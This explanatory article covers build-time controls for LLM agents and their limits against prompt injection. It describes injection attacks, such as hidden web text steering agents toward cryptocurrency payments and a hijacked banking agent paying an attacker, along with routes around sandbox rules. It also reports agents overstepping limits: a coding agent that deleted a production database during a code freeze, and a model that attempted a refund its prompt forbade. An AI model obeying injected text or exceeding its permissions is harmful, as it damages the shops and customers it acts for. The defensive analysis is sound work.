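# Build-time restrictions on LLM agents and their limits against prompt injection

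## Agents, tools and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a database search or a payment function and reading the results before it chooses the next call. Companies use agents to write software, sort email and answer customers. Agents often read text written by people unknown to their developers and users, and that text can steer what an agent does next. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection. It has no general fix, and in June 2026 Ariel Fogel, of the software-security foundation OWASP, still described it as an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

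Nobody can yet build a model that injected text never misleads, so developers also limit what a misled agent can do. They set many of these limits at build time, before the agent runs, when they write its instructions, choose its tools, set bounds on those tools and review the result. If neither the agent nor anything it reads can alter those choices afterwards, some harms become impossible. For example, a support agent without a tool for deleting accounts cannot delete one, whatever a customer writes to it. Other harms remain possible, such as a wrong refund from an agent that is allowed to issue refunds.

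### One turn of the agent loop

For example, a support agent at an online shop might have four tools: `read_ticket` fetches a customer's message, `look_up_order` fetches an order's record, `issue_refund` refunds a customer, and `send_reply` emails an answer. Customers write the tickets. The agent's user is a staff member who asks it to deal with a ticket.

A harness is the ordinary software around the model that builds the model's input, receives the tool calls the model proposes, and executes or refuses them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does this. The support agent would work in much the same way.

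Before each query to the model, the harness assembles an input from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), a description of every tool, the user's request, and any output from earlier steps. The description of `issue_refund`, for example, would give the tool's name, a sentence on what it does, and the arguments it takes, such as an order number and an amount. In Codex, every message also has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority), which indicates how much weight the model should give it.

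The software converts this input into tokens, integers that stand for pieces of text, and the model generates further tokens one after another. The output is either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own". The model outputs a tool's name and a set of arguments, and the developer's code runs the operation, except for a few tools, such as web search, that Anthropic's servers run. For a developer's own tool, the model receives only the description and the result, not the code.

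The harness appends the result to the input and queries the model again. For a lost parcel, the whole turn might go like this:

1. The input holds the system prompt, the four tool descriptions and the request to handle ticket 812. The model proposes `read_ticket` for that number. The harness runs it and appends the customer's text.
2. The complaint and an order number are now in the input, and the model proposes `look_up_order`. The harness appends the record: €40, parcel lost in transit.
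3. The model proposes `issue_refund` for €40. The harness calls the payment system and appends the confirmation.
4. The model proposes `send_reply` with an apology, and the harness sends it.
5. The model produces a short report for the staff member and no further call, so the turn ends.

Each input in Codex is an exact prefix of the next, which lets the provider reuse earlier computation, as Bolin explains. The design also affects security because the customer's text, once step 1 has brought it in, is still in the input when the model proposes a refund in step 3 and writes an email in step 4. The text stays through later turns until the conversation grows too long and the harness replaces it with a shorter version, which may still contain the substance of the customer's text.

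Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026) model the agent loop as a control system in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. At each step, the agent updates its memory from the old memory, the new observation, its previous reasoning and the feedback on its last action. It then draws a plan from the memory and the observation, and an action from the plan and the memory. The equations don't distinguish an observation that informs the choice of action from one that dictates it.

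### One stream of text

The word "injection" comes from an older weakness in websites. Many sites once built database queries by joining a fixed command in the language SQL with whatever a visitor had typed into a form, so a visitor who typed SQL could make the database run it. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, saw the same mistake in programs that used GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. A translation service, for example, would join a fixed instruction to translate with the visitor's text. Riley Goodside had just shown that if the text was itself an instruction, the model could follow it instead of translating it. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022. The company Preamble had already reported the weakness to OpenAI that May, as "command injection".

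Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. Willison hoped for a model interface with the same separation. Niel Thiart pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had separate fields for the instruction and the input, and that injection through the input field still worked. By April 2023 Willison thought a real separation "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the current design of language models.

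David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre writing in December 2025, traces the problem to how models process input in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database engine handles commands and values differently, while a language model uses all of its input to predict the next token. Developers can label a passage as data and train a model to give instructions in such passages less weight. Both measures make attacks harder, but the model still processes instructions and data through the same mechanism. The roles in Codex's messages are labels of this kind, so they influence the model's behaviour but do not guarantee it. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection, though this is a judgement about current models and not a proof about all possible ones.

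### Direct and indirect injection

In Goodside's examples, the attacker typed directly into the system. This is direct injection, in which the attacker is the user and typically wants a forbidden answer or a look at the system prompt. Indirect injection arrives in data that the agent reads while working for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion tools and the researchers' own test applications. Invisible text on a web page was enough to affect Bing's model when it read the page for a visitor.

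An indirect attacker only has to place text where the agent will later read it, which doesn't require an account on the system. Greshake and colleagues list web pages, social media posts, code repositories and emails as possible places. They compare processing untrusted text to executing arbitrary code. Depending on the agent's tools, an attack might leak data, call other services, or spread to more victims by email. Attackers have since adopted the method. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text that aimed to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

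The two forms overlap when an innocent user copies text from an attacker's page and pastes it into a request, a case that Greshake and colleagues also describe. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) drops the distinction. It is still useful for the support agent because it matches a difference in rights. The staff member who starts the turn may order a refund, while the customer who wrote the ticket may only ask for one.

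### Trusted and untrusted parts of the support agent

The shop's developers wrote the system prompt, the four tool descriptions, the code behind the tools and the harness. These count as trusted, assuming the developers are honest and competent and nobody has changed the parts since. The staff member's request also counts as trusted. A ticket is untrusted data because anyone who can open one can write anything in it.

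| Tool | Who writes what comes back | What a call changes |
|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Any outsider | Nothing |
| `look_up_order` | The shop, apart from fields the customer filled in, such as a delivery note | Nothing |
| `issue_refund` | The payment system | Money leaves the shop |
| `send_reply` | The mail system | Text leaves the shop, possibly with order data in it |

The model is harder to classify. It is not an adversary, and its proposals on an ordinary ticket may be good. But once a ticket is in its input, an outsider may in effect have chosen the next call it proposes, so a cautious designer treats every proposed call as if the ticket's author could have written it. David C similarly estimates damage by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. For the support agent, that means refunds the shop does not owe and emails that disclose other people's orders.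 The worst case is much milder for a customer-service chatbot that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues sketch, which can only fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to a settings page.

### The confused deputy and least privilege

The support agent's problem is older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in its home directory because it kept a statistics file in it. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. When one user named the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

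The user supplied the file name and the compiler supplied the permission, but nothing tied one to the other. No part of the system had malfunctioned. Hardy used the term "confused deputy" for a program that holds authority from two sources and has no way to specify which to use. The support agent is also a confused deputy if a ticket's author dictates a refund and the agent issues it with the shop's authority.

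Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which the user didn't have. This works because the compiler's code fixes which reference goes with which output. Nothing in a language model fixes that pairing, so David C calls it "inherently confusable". He repeats a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would remove the support agent's access to `issue_refund` as soon as it opened a ticket, since customers may not issue refunds. This would keep the shop's money safe, but a human would have to issue every refund.

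Least privilege is the older and more modest principle that a program should have only the privileges its job requires. Saltzer (1973) described it in an MIT memo, *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, and credited the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Saltzer wanted a version of the operating system Multics that inspectors could certify as secure, and he argued that least privilege would reduce their work because nobody has to audit a connection that cannot exist. For instance, Multics ran its command processor outside the privileged core, so an inspector of the core's process scheduler did not have to check whether the command processor wrote into the scheduler's table.

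Least privilege gives the support agent four tools instead of forty, so it can do far fewer kinds of damage, but the agent can still be tricked into misusing the tools it keeps. If Tymshare's compiler had been allowed to write only its statistics file in that directory, the billing file would have survived. A user could still have named the statistics file, which Hardy notes also needs protection. The support agent's refund tool carries a similar risk, because the job requires it and least privilege therefore leaves it in place.

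### Measuring attacks and usefulness

Researchers measure an agent's resistance by its attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. They also report benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes without an attack. Neither measure is very informative without the other. For example, a support agent whose harness refuses every call has an attack success rate of zero but cannot issue refunds.

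*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark that measures both. It simulates four settings (office work, the chat service Slack, travel booking and banking) and fills them with harmless invented data, with places where an attack can insert text. The benchmark has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as a transfer to the attacker's account. Within each setting, every task is paired with every goal, which gives 629 security cases in total; banking, with 16 tasks and 9 goals, contributes 144. Each task and each goal has a small deterministic program that inspects the simulated environment after the run and determines whether the agent achieved it. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge. They also report utility under attack, the share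 of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without any adversarial side effects.

An attack success rate reflects only the attacks that were tested. AgentDojo therefore lets researchers add new attacks, including ones that target a particular defence, and count a case as lost if any attack in a collection succeeds. Even an accurate low rate may mean little protection against an attacker who can try repeatedly. If the support agent pays out a false refund on 5% of attacked tickets, and each ticket's outcome is independent, an attacker who sends 50 has a 92% chance of getting at least one refund.

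## What is fixed at build time and what enforces it

An attacker who can keep sending tickets will probably mislead the model eventually, so developers want limits that hold no matter what the model proposes. They can fix six parts of the support agent before it runs. Something other than the model has to enforce each restriction, because the model reads the attacker's text.

### The parts developers can freeze

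| Part | Example for the support agent | What keeps it fixed during a run |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The shop's instructions on tone and refunds | The harness loads the text from a file that the agent cannot write to |
| Tool registry | Four tools, each with its description and code | The harness refuses any name outside the registry |
| Limits on arguments | No refund above €100 | A policy gate, or the tool's own code, checks the values before anything runs |
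| Credentials | A token that can read orders but not change them | The order database refuses anything the token does not cover |
| Network and file access | Connections to the shop's ticket, order, payment and mail systems only | The operating system, a container or the cloud network blocks the rest |
| Model version | One named version | The provider, or the shop if it runs the model itself |

Many developers connect tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. Its rules for tools, *Tools* (2026), give each tool a name, a description and a schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the arguments the tool accepts. The server that runs the tool must validate every input. A schema can require each call to `issue_refund` to include an order number and a numeric amount. But checking that the refund doesn't exceed the order's price needs extra code, because the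 price is in the order database.

A credential is a secret, such as a token, that proves to a service what its holder may do. Hill's article for software engineers, *Build-time is where agent security is won or lost*, recommends short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, such as one that can only read tickets. The service then checks the token's permissions itself. In an example from Casdoor's *MCP error handling*, a server rejects a request to add a record because the caller's token only permits reading. This check still works when a bug in the harness lets a bad call through.

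Network limits work similarly. Hill points out that an agent with no network route to a production database cannot delete it, whether an attacker, a confused model or a runaway loop causes the attempt.

The model version is harder to control. If a provider hosts the model, developers can only name a version in their requests and rely on the provider to serve it.

### Instructions and checks

A model may act against its system prompt even when the prompt is frozen at build time. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, text in a prompt or in `CLAUDE.md` (a file of standing instructions) influences what the model tries to do. Permission rules determine what it can do, and the Claude Code software enforces them without relying on the model.

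Many developers nevertheless write their restrictions as text. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers of agent products. The developers typically put "agent policies" into prompts, for instance to enforce users' permissions. Eight named violations of such policies as a risk, and one said the constraints on their agent were "not really constraints".

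Commercial products also mix the two. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 59 academic papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. Their table of written policies lists 14 layers in 11 products, including three for Claude Code and two for Cursor, another coding tool. They count 5 of the 14 as relying on the model to obey text, which they compare to asking the agent to promise to behave.

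Hill describes a 2025 case in which a coding agent deleted a production database during a declared code freeze. The agent still had a route to the database and a credential for deleting tables after the freeze was declared. The shop must still use text to give its support agent some kinds of guidance, such as how to judge whether a complaint is convincing. But a limit on refund size is easy to check in code, so the shop has no reason to leave it to the prompt.

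### A call to an unregistered tool

Suppose a ticket misleads the model into proposing `delete_account`, a tool the shop never registered:

1. The model outputs the name `delete_account` and a customer number. So far this is only text.
2. The harness parses the output and looks up the name in the registry.
3. The lookup finds no entry, so the harness has no code to run and no service to contact.
4. The harness appends an error message to the input and queries the model again.

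No step involves asking the model whether the deletion would be wise. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) publish the procedure for their own harness in *Agentao*. If a proposal is invalid, the harness sends the model an error message and moves on to the next proposal, so the invalid one never reaches the permission check or the code that executes calls.

Under the Model Context Protocol, a server reports an unknown tool name as a protocol error, which a model is unlikely to be able to fix. If the tool exists but a value is out of range, the server returns an explanation as a tool result so that the model can correct the value and retry. A model misled by prompt injection can also retry, so a limit on refunds, for example, has to hold on every attempt.

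Registering a tool doesn't guarantee that every call to it will run. Jin and colleagues separate registration, which determines the tools a model can see and call, from authorisation, which determines whether a particular call may run now. Their authorisation rules check the tool's name, the arguments and the state of the session, and each rule results in "allow", "ask" or "deny". The harness could therefore refuse a refund of €4,000 even though `issue_refund` is registered.

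Anthropic's toolkit for building agents on Claude Code puts each tool call through up to six checks in a fixed order. First, the developer's code can block the call. Deny rules come next, followed by rules that require confirmation, the session's general permission mode, and allow rules. Finally, a function that the developer supplies decides any call the earlier checks left undecided. A deny rule blocks a call even if the developer's code approved it at the first check.

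### Allowlists and denylists

The tool registry is an allowlist of what the agent may call, and the harness refuses everything else. A denylist blocks only what it names. If the shop leaves a needed tool off an allowlist, the agent fails at some task and somebody notices. A gap in a denylist may stay hidden until an attacker uses it. Chen and Lin (2026) found in *One Goal, Many Commands* that between 69.0% and 98.6% of 1,709 real denylists for agents' shell commands did not fully block what they were meant to block.

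Most real systems combine the two, so it matters what happens to a call that no list mentions. Jin and colleagues' procedure runs a registered call that matches no rule, unless the tool is flagged as requiring confirmation. Hill proposes a gate that denies by default, but only for a list of destructive actions, such as deleting files, changing payments and sending mass emails. The harness stops a listed action unless someone has authorised it for that run, but it would not stop a destructive action missing from the list.

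In Anthropic's toolkit, the `allowedTools` setting approves the listed tools in advance but leaves unlisted tools available to the model, so its name can mislead developers. In the mode that skips permission prompts, an agent whose `allowedTools` contains only the file-reading tool can still edit files and run shell commands. To restrict an agent, developers combine the setting with the `dontAsk` mode, which refuses any call that would otherwise prompt for permission. Calls that never needed approval, such as reading files in the working directory, still run. A separate setting, `disallowedTools`, hides a built-in tool from the model entirely.

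Wang and colleagues report that every public incident in their survey came from a system that permitted everything until users restricted it. In one incident, apparently the same case that Hill describes, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database in July 2025. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion to a sandbox (an environment that restricts what a program can reach) that gave the agent write access to production during a development task. The survey is weak evidence for refusing by default, because it does not account for how many people used each kind of system.

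### When a restriction becomes fixed

The harness applies the refund limit at every step, but the shop may have chosen that limit months earlier. The binding time is when the limit is chosen. A later choice can take more into account, such as the user, the task or the exact arguments, but untrusted text may by then have influenced whoever or whatever makes the choice.

Reviewers can read and test a build-time restriction before any customer writes a ticket, and it is the same in every run. However, it can't adapt to the case. If the agent can refund at most €100, a customer whose €900 coat got lost has to wait for a human.

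At the start of a session, the harness can identify the user. The Model Context Protocol lets a server offer different tools depending on the caller's credentials, so a trainee who may not issue refunds could get an agent with three tools and no refund tool. The agent keeps those tools for the whole session, even for tasks that need fewer. The specification also lets a server's tool list change over time, so a harness that always accepts the current list has no frozen registry. Developers who want one have to pin a reviewed copy of the list.

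**Start of a task.** If the staff member asks for help with ticket 812, the harness could limit the agent to that ticket and the orders of the customer who opened it, instead of allowing access to every order. The harness has to set this limit from the request and the shop's own records before the model reads the ticket, or the ticket's author could influence the limit.

At the level of **a single step**, the exact arguments are known, so a person can approve one particular refund, for instance. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, give an example of why this may be necessary. A user asks an agent to copy a configuration file from another project, and later asks it to publish the new project. The agent publishes the file, including a secret key it contains. The researchers observed this with Claude 4.5 Haiku. A fixed, general rule could prevent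 it only with a blanket restriction, such as no network access, which they expect users to disable quickly.

In this design, the harness sends a separate sandbox policy with each call, and small sandboxes inside the tool's code apply it to the actual file path or network address. This gives precise control, but tool developers have to add the sandboxes to their code. The design also relies on somebody having already supplied the right policy.

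Production systems mostly fix their policies early. Of the 14 policy layers that Wang and colleagues list, 11 are static, or defined before deployment, and the other three take effect at the start of a session. Four of the academic papers propose policies that change during execution, but none of the products has such a policy.

### Layers of enforcement

Wang and colleagues also compare where systems enforce their boundaries, and rank the layers by how hard they are to bypass:

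| Layer | Example | What a bypass requires |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Claude Code's list of blocked commands | A bug in the application or a successful prompt injection |
| Framework | Limits on tools in LangChain, a library for building agents | Somewhat more than for the application |
| Operating system | The sandbox of OpenAI's Codex | A vulnerability in the operating system |
| Virtual machine or container | The separate cloud machine in which the agent Manus runs | An escape from the machine or container |
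| Cloud platform | Access permissions in Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models | The most, in the survey's ranking |

The ranking is the authors' judgement from public documentation, and they did not test any bypasses. Injected text in a ticket cannot change how code compares a refund with €100, but it may lead an agent to a route that the code doesn't cover. In Claude Code, for example, a rule against reading a file applies to the built-in file tools and to the file commands that the software recognises. According to Anthropic, it does not apply to a script that opens the file itself. The operating-system sandbox covers such a script because it restricts shell commands and every process they start.

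Lower layers are harder to bypass but have less information about the task. The operating system can block a connection to an unknown server, but it cannot distinguish a €40 refund from a €4,000 one, since both are encrypted messages to the same payment system. The support agent therefore needs a check on amounts in the harness or the refund tool, as well as a narrowly scoped token and network limits. Many products combine two or three layers.

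Adam and colleagues note that stronger isolation, such as containers and virtual machines, confines an agent's useful effects along with its harmful ones and uses considerable computing resources. A sandbox around a whole tool server avoids much of this, but its single general policy is hard to adapt to each request.

### Boundaries that widen during use

A lecture at UT Austin distinguishes what an agent can access from when it must ask a human. The operating system enforces the access limits, and approval settings determine when the agent must ask. In many products, though, answering an approval prompt changes what the agent can do later.

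Wang and colleagues examined 21 production systems, 16 of which let people configure boundaries on tools, files, networks or other resources. They rate boundaries fixed at startup as the strongest, because these cannot drift. Examples are Manus's cloud machines and the sandbox mode in Codex once a user has chosen it. But the most common arrangement is "expand-only", meaning that people can widen the boundary during a session but not narrow it.

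An agent's permissions can expand after build time, typically through "always allow" buttons. When a shell command needs approval in Claude Code, the user can choose "Yes, don't ask again". The software then saves an allow rule, and later commands that match it run without a prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, this approval is permanent for that command in that project directory, while an approval for editing files lasts until the session ends. Approving one line that combines several commands can save up to five rules. Users can also give the agent access to more directories at startup, during a session or permanently.

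The support agent's permissions could drift in the same way. At first, a staff member has to confirm each refund. After a morning of legitimate tickets, they choose "always allow" for `issue_refund`. The next ticket is malicious, and the agent issues the refund without anyone reviewing it. The system prompt, the registry and the code are unchanged, but the agent can now issue refunds without confirmation.

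Wang and colleagues note that a single coding task can trigger dozens of prompts, which gives people an understandable reason to click the button. They found few products that show users how far access has grown. They think users rarely narrow it again, but they did no user study to confirm this. Claude Code does let users view their saved rules and revoke access.

A sandbox can reduce approval prompts without adding permissions. The agent works freely inside it and asks only when it needs something outside. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reports that this cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. The method depends on a well-chosen sandbox, which Replit's agent did not have. For the support agent, the shop can leave out the "always allow" option, but each refund then needs one confirmation.

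### Whether developers can know the agent's needs in advance

Hill argues that a team with resources for only one layer of security should choose build-time controls. Better prompts and output filters help only if the model behaves, while a missing tool or credential limits a hijacked model just as much. Hill adds that a small set of tools also makes the agent better at its job, because a model chooses less well among fifty tool descriptions than among six, but gives no measurements for this.

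By contrast, 12 of the 35 IBM developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed described a trade-off between reducing risk and the agent's performance, and one said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the agent is. Both views can be right. The shop loses nothing by removing a tool that no ticket requires, but without `issue_refund` the agent could not do a central part of its work.

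Wang and colleagues object that users cannot specify every permission before a task begins, because new sub-goals appear, outside conditions change, and the agent has to revise its plan. They conclude that no static, upfront scheme can be a complete solution. Some decisions also depend on meaning that a list of forbidden operations doesn't capture. For example, whether an agent can safely delete all temporary files in a project depends on how the user works. They therefore want people to stay involved while the agent runs. All 21 systems already involve people this way, though Wang and colleagues consider the current methods tiring and poorly designed.

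The objection is strongest for agents with open-ended work, such as the coding and computer-use agents that make up much of the survey. A support agent handles the same few kinds of request every day, so its developers can list most of what it needs. If it has no tool for exchanges, it can pass those requests to a colleague. Decisions about meaning are still a problem for this agent. A fixed limit keeps each refund at or below €100, but it cannot be used to check whether a customer who reports a missing parcel is telling the truth.

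## What a fixed set of tools guarantees

Developers can state exactly what a tool registry and its argument limits guarantee together. Let R be the registry. For each tool r in R, let A(r) be the set of arguments that the policy gate accepts. (The policy gate is the code in the harness that accepts or refuses each proposed call.) The guarantee is:

*Every call that the harness executes is a pair (r, a) with r in R and a in A(r), whatever the model outputs.*

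For the support agent, R has four members. A(`issue_refund`) might contain every combination of an existing order number and an amount up to €100, and A(`read_ticket`) might contain every existing ticket number. The permitted calls are all pairs of a tool in R and an element of A for that tool, and no other call runs.

### Why it holds for a hijacked model

The harness runs a call only if the tool's name is in R and the arguments are in A(r). It checks both conditions at every step, so the guarantee holds for a run of any length. The guarantee does not depend on how the model behaves, so it holds even if an attacker controls every output of the model.

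*ToolFence* (2026) describes the same arrangement in symbols. At step t, the model proposes a set of calls C_t, and a trusted controller passes a subset E_t to the tools. The design assumes that the controller is trustworthy but does not assume that the model can resist injection.

However, the guarantee applies to one call at a time. A hijacked model can still choose which permitted calls to make and in what order, and with 100 permitted calls there are ten billion possible sequences of five. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) gives an example from AgentDojo's banking tasks, in which the agent plans a single payment, for a bill. A hijacked agent pays the attacker first and then the bill. The monitor allows both payments, so only the number of payments reveals the attack.

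A fixed set of tools rules out some actions, but it doesn't ensure that the agent does its job. For example, an agent that ignores every ticket still stays within its permitted set.

### What has to be true

The guarantee depends on four assumptions about the software around the model. One is that every effect passes through the harness, which security engineers call complete mediation. The computer-checked theorems in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) require the model to reach tools and untrusted sources only through a monitor that decides one request at a time. AgentDojo's harness meets this condition because it checks and executes every call itself. The shop would violate it by leaving the payment system's credential on a machine where the agent can start other programs. Such a program could then issue a refund that the gate never checks.

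Brooker's *Agent Safety is a Box* describes a cloud design that enforces complete mediation through the network. The agent runs in an isolated environment that blocks all outbound traffic except to a gateway that checks tool calls.

The registry must also stay the same while the agent runs. If the support agent could edit the file that lists its tools, a malicious ticket could lead it to add `delete_account` and then call it. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a design in which an agent can propose calls but cannot change the rules or issue approvals. The paper notes that the safeguard for this boundary does not isolate arbitrary Python code, so it may fail if the agent can run its own code in the same process.

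Tools must do only what they declare. The gate compares names and values but does not check what a tool's code does afterwards. If `look_up_order` also copied each record to a public log, every permitted lookup would leak a customer's data. Brooker thinks cloud services already meet much of this requirement, because their developers assume clients may be hostile and strictly limit each client's access. Separately, the code must not change after reviewers have seen it.

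Finally, the trusted base has to be sound. It includes the harness, the gate, the gate's rules and any data the gate reads. A rule against refunding more than the customer paid is useless if the gate takes the price from the ticket, where the customer can write any number. Shivakumar and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a monitor correctly follows its rule to use the address in a company directory, but someone has compromised the directory.

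Computer-checked proofs can shrink the trusted base but not eliminate it. Shivakumar and colleagues proved properties of their monitor in Lean, a language for such proofs, but they still trust the Python code that translates the rules and the compiler for the Lean code.

### The assumptions of a compliance theorem

Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, give a more detailed list of assumptions. They describe a working system in which agents check the identity of applicants for consumer credit. An audit program reads the log of each case and either marks it complete or sends it to a human. They prove that it marks a case complete if and only if the case satisfied five rules. One rule is that an agent used only the tools and capabilities allowed for its role. The theorem depends on these assumptions:

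| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| Every tool call and every model query goes through the checks | A call outside them leaves no record, so the audit can pass a case that broke the rules |
| The log records every field that the rules test | A case can satisfy a rule only because there is nothing to test |
| The checks on permissions, policies and personal data give correct answers | The gate accepts a call that it should refuse |
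| The software that removes personal data runs inside the permitted region | Personal data leaves the region before its removal |
| Nobody can alter the log | The audit examines a false history |

Guda and colleagues consider the first failure the most important in practice. A developer can cause it by calling a service directly from a script. They also found problems with the content of the rules. The agents' accounts initially had far more permissions than any single task needed, because the company's access management system was designed for human employees. Later, the agents applied an outdated identity-check policy to some customers because a reviewer had not yet approved the new version. An internal audit found this problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed.

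Even if all five assumptions hold, the theorem does not cover the use of a permitted tool for a bad purpose. It shows that an auditor can reconstruct how the system reached a decision, but not that the decision was right.

### Shells, code interpreters and web requests

The guarantee can be true and still offer almost no protection. Suppose the shop's developers add `run_shell`, a tool that runs any command on the agent's machine. A(`run_shell`) is then the set of all strings. Every executed call is still in the permitted set, but the set now includes commands that delete files or start new programs. The agent can do whatever the operating system allows, and the list of tools hardly matters. A code interpreter has the same effect.

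A general web-request tool is almost as broad. The shop might add one so the agent can read a courier's tracking page, but the agent could also use it to send order data to any server that accepts it.

Developers could try to filter the arguments, but Chen and Lin's results on denylists for shell commands suggest that such filters often have gaps. A safer option would be a narrower tool, such as `track_parcel`, which accepts only an order number and builds the courier's web address in its own code. An attacker could then make the agent look up the wrong parcel, but could not choose which server it contacts.

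Coding agents almost always need a shell, so their developers have to place the limits outside it. In Brooker's design, an agent may run code it has written because the code runs inside the isolated environment. Such code can waste computing time or damage local files, but it can pay a refund only by sending a request through the gateway, where the usual checks apply. The environment must not contain any credential that works without the gateway.

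Even a narrow tool can accept broad arguments. The gate can restrict `send_reply` to the customer who opened the ticket, but the body of the email can contain any text. The guarantee therefore covers who receives the email, but not whether its contents are true.

### The most a refund tool can lose

A shop can calculate its worst possible loss from refunds if its refund rules are exact. Brooker, who works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services, gives a sample policy in Cedar, a language for access rules, that permits a refund only if the amount is below 500. He adds in the text that a refund may not exceed the purchase price and that each order may have only one refund. The sample policy does not enforce these two rules, which depend on the order's price and refund history.

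Suppose the shop enforces all three rules, in dollars, in place of its €100 limit. The worst loss is the sum, over every order that the agent can reach, of the order's price or $499.99, whichever is lower. For three orders of $40, $120 and $450, that is $610, assuming the shop owes none of the refunds. Leaving out a rule changes the result considerably:

| Rules that the gate enforces | Worst loss on the three orders |
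|---|---|
| None, only the list of four tools | No limit |
| Each refund under $500 | No limit, because the agent can repeat refunds |
| Under $500 and no more than the price | No limit, for the same reason |
| Under $500 and one refund per order | $1,499.97 |
| All three | $610 |

"No limit" means that the agent's rules set none. The payment system may have its own, or the account may run out of money.

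The $610 figure holds for any injected text, including text that nobody has invented yet. But an exact bound can still be too high. If the agent can reach 10,000 orders of $60 each, the worst loss is $600,000, even though each refund is far below $500. The shop can reduce this by limiting the agent to the orders of the customer who opened the ticket. It can also set a call budget, which *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* includes among its defences. With a budget of 20 refunds a day, the shop could lose at most $1,200 a day on the $60 orders, but the twenty-first customer with a valid complaint would have to wait for a human.

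### Rules that depend on earlier calls

To enforce one refund per order, the gate needs a record of earlier calls, h. The permitted arguments then depend on this record, so A(r) becomes A(r, h). The rule that computes A(r, h) is still fixed at build time, but developers have to keep the record accurate.

For example, the payment system might stop responding during a refund, so the gate gets no confirmation of whether the money has moved. If the gate counts only confirmed refunds, the agent may try again and pay twice. Shivakumar and colleagues count each attempt before the tool runs, so failed attempts count too. This prevents double payment, but a customer whose refund failed may need help from a human.

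Simultaneous calls cause a similar problem. If two requests to refund the $450 order arrive together, the gate could check both before recording either, and the shop would lose $900. Shivakumar and colleagues therefore assume one call at a time in their proofs, while *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* requires that software issuing parallel calls present them to the monitor in some order. A refund that staff make by hand can cause the same error unless it is in the gate's record.

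Changing such rules between builds can have surprising effects. Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of an agent that may delete file A once and file B once. Its monitor searches a list of permissions in order, with the one for B before the one for A. A developer then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B, which is a legitimate task. But it can now delete A a second time, which was forbidden before the change.

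Their software looks for changes that break legitimate tasks. In a test on 51 changes they wrote themselves, it approved all 21 that preserved every task and none of the 30 that did not. An approved change can still be unsafe. For an agent that emails a report, raising the limit on emails preserved every task but also allowed the agent to send the report twice.

### Rules about the order of calls

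An agent can also do harm by making permitted calls in the wrong order, such as looking up an order before it has confirmed who the customer is. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C to prevent this. Developers can write a "before" rule, which has this form:

*Whenever the agent calls tool P at step t, it must have called tool Q at some earlier step, and the two calls must satisfy a given condition.*

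In the retail example, P fetches the details of an order and Q finds a customer by email address. The condition is that Q succeeded and that the customer it found owns the order.

Agent-C keeps a record of all calls and results. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record and translates the record and the rules into logical formulas. It then uses Z3, a program that tests whether a set of formulas can all be true, to check whether the run can still comply with the rules. If it can't, Agent-C blocks the call and the model has to generate another. Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record complies with the rules before Agent-C approves a call, it still complies afterwards. The proof assumes that the set of tools is fixed and that no other process changes the tools' data.

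Some rules require a later call, such as a rule that the agent must close any file it opens. Agent-C cannot force the model to make that call, because the model may stop first. The run then ends with an error, and the theorem about whole runs covers only runs that end without one.

The researchers tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. They used 165 ordinary tasks and 34 in which the customer wanted something the rules forbade. In one, a customer asked for a refund to a PayPal account instead of the card used for the order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund although its system prompt prohibited it. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human. Such a rule limits who can receive the shop's money, but it would not lower the $610 bound.

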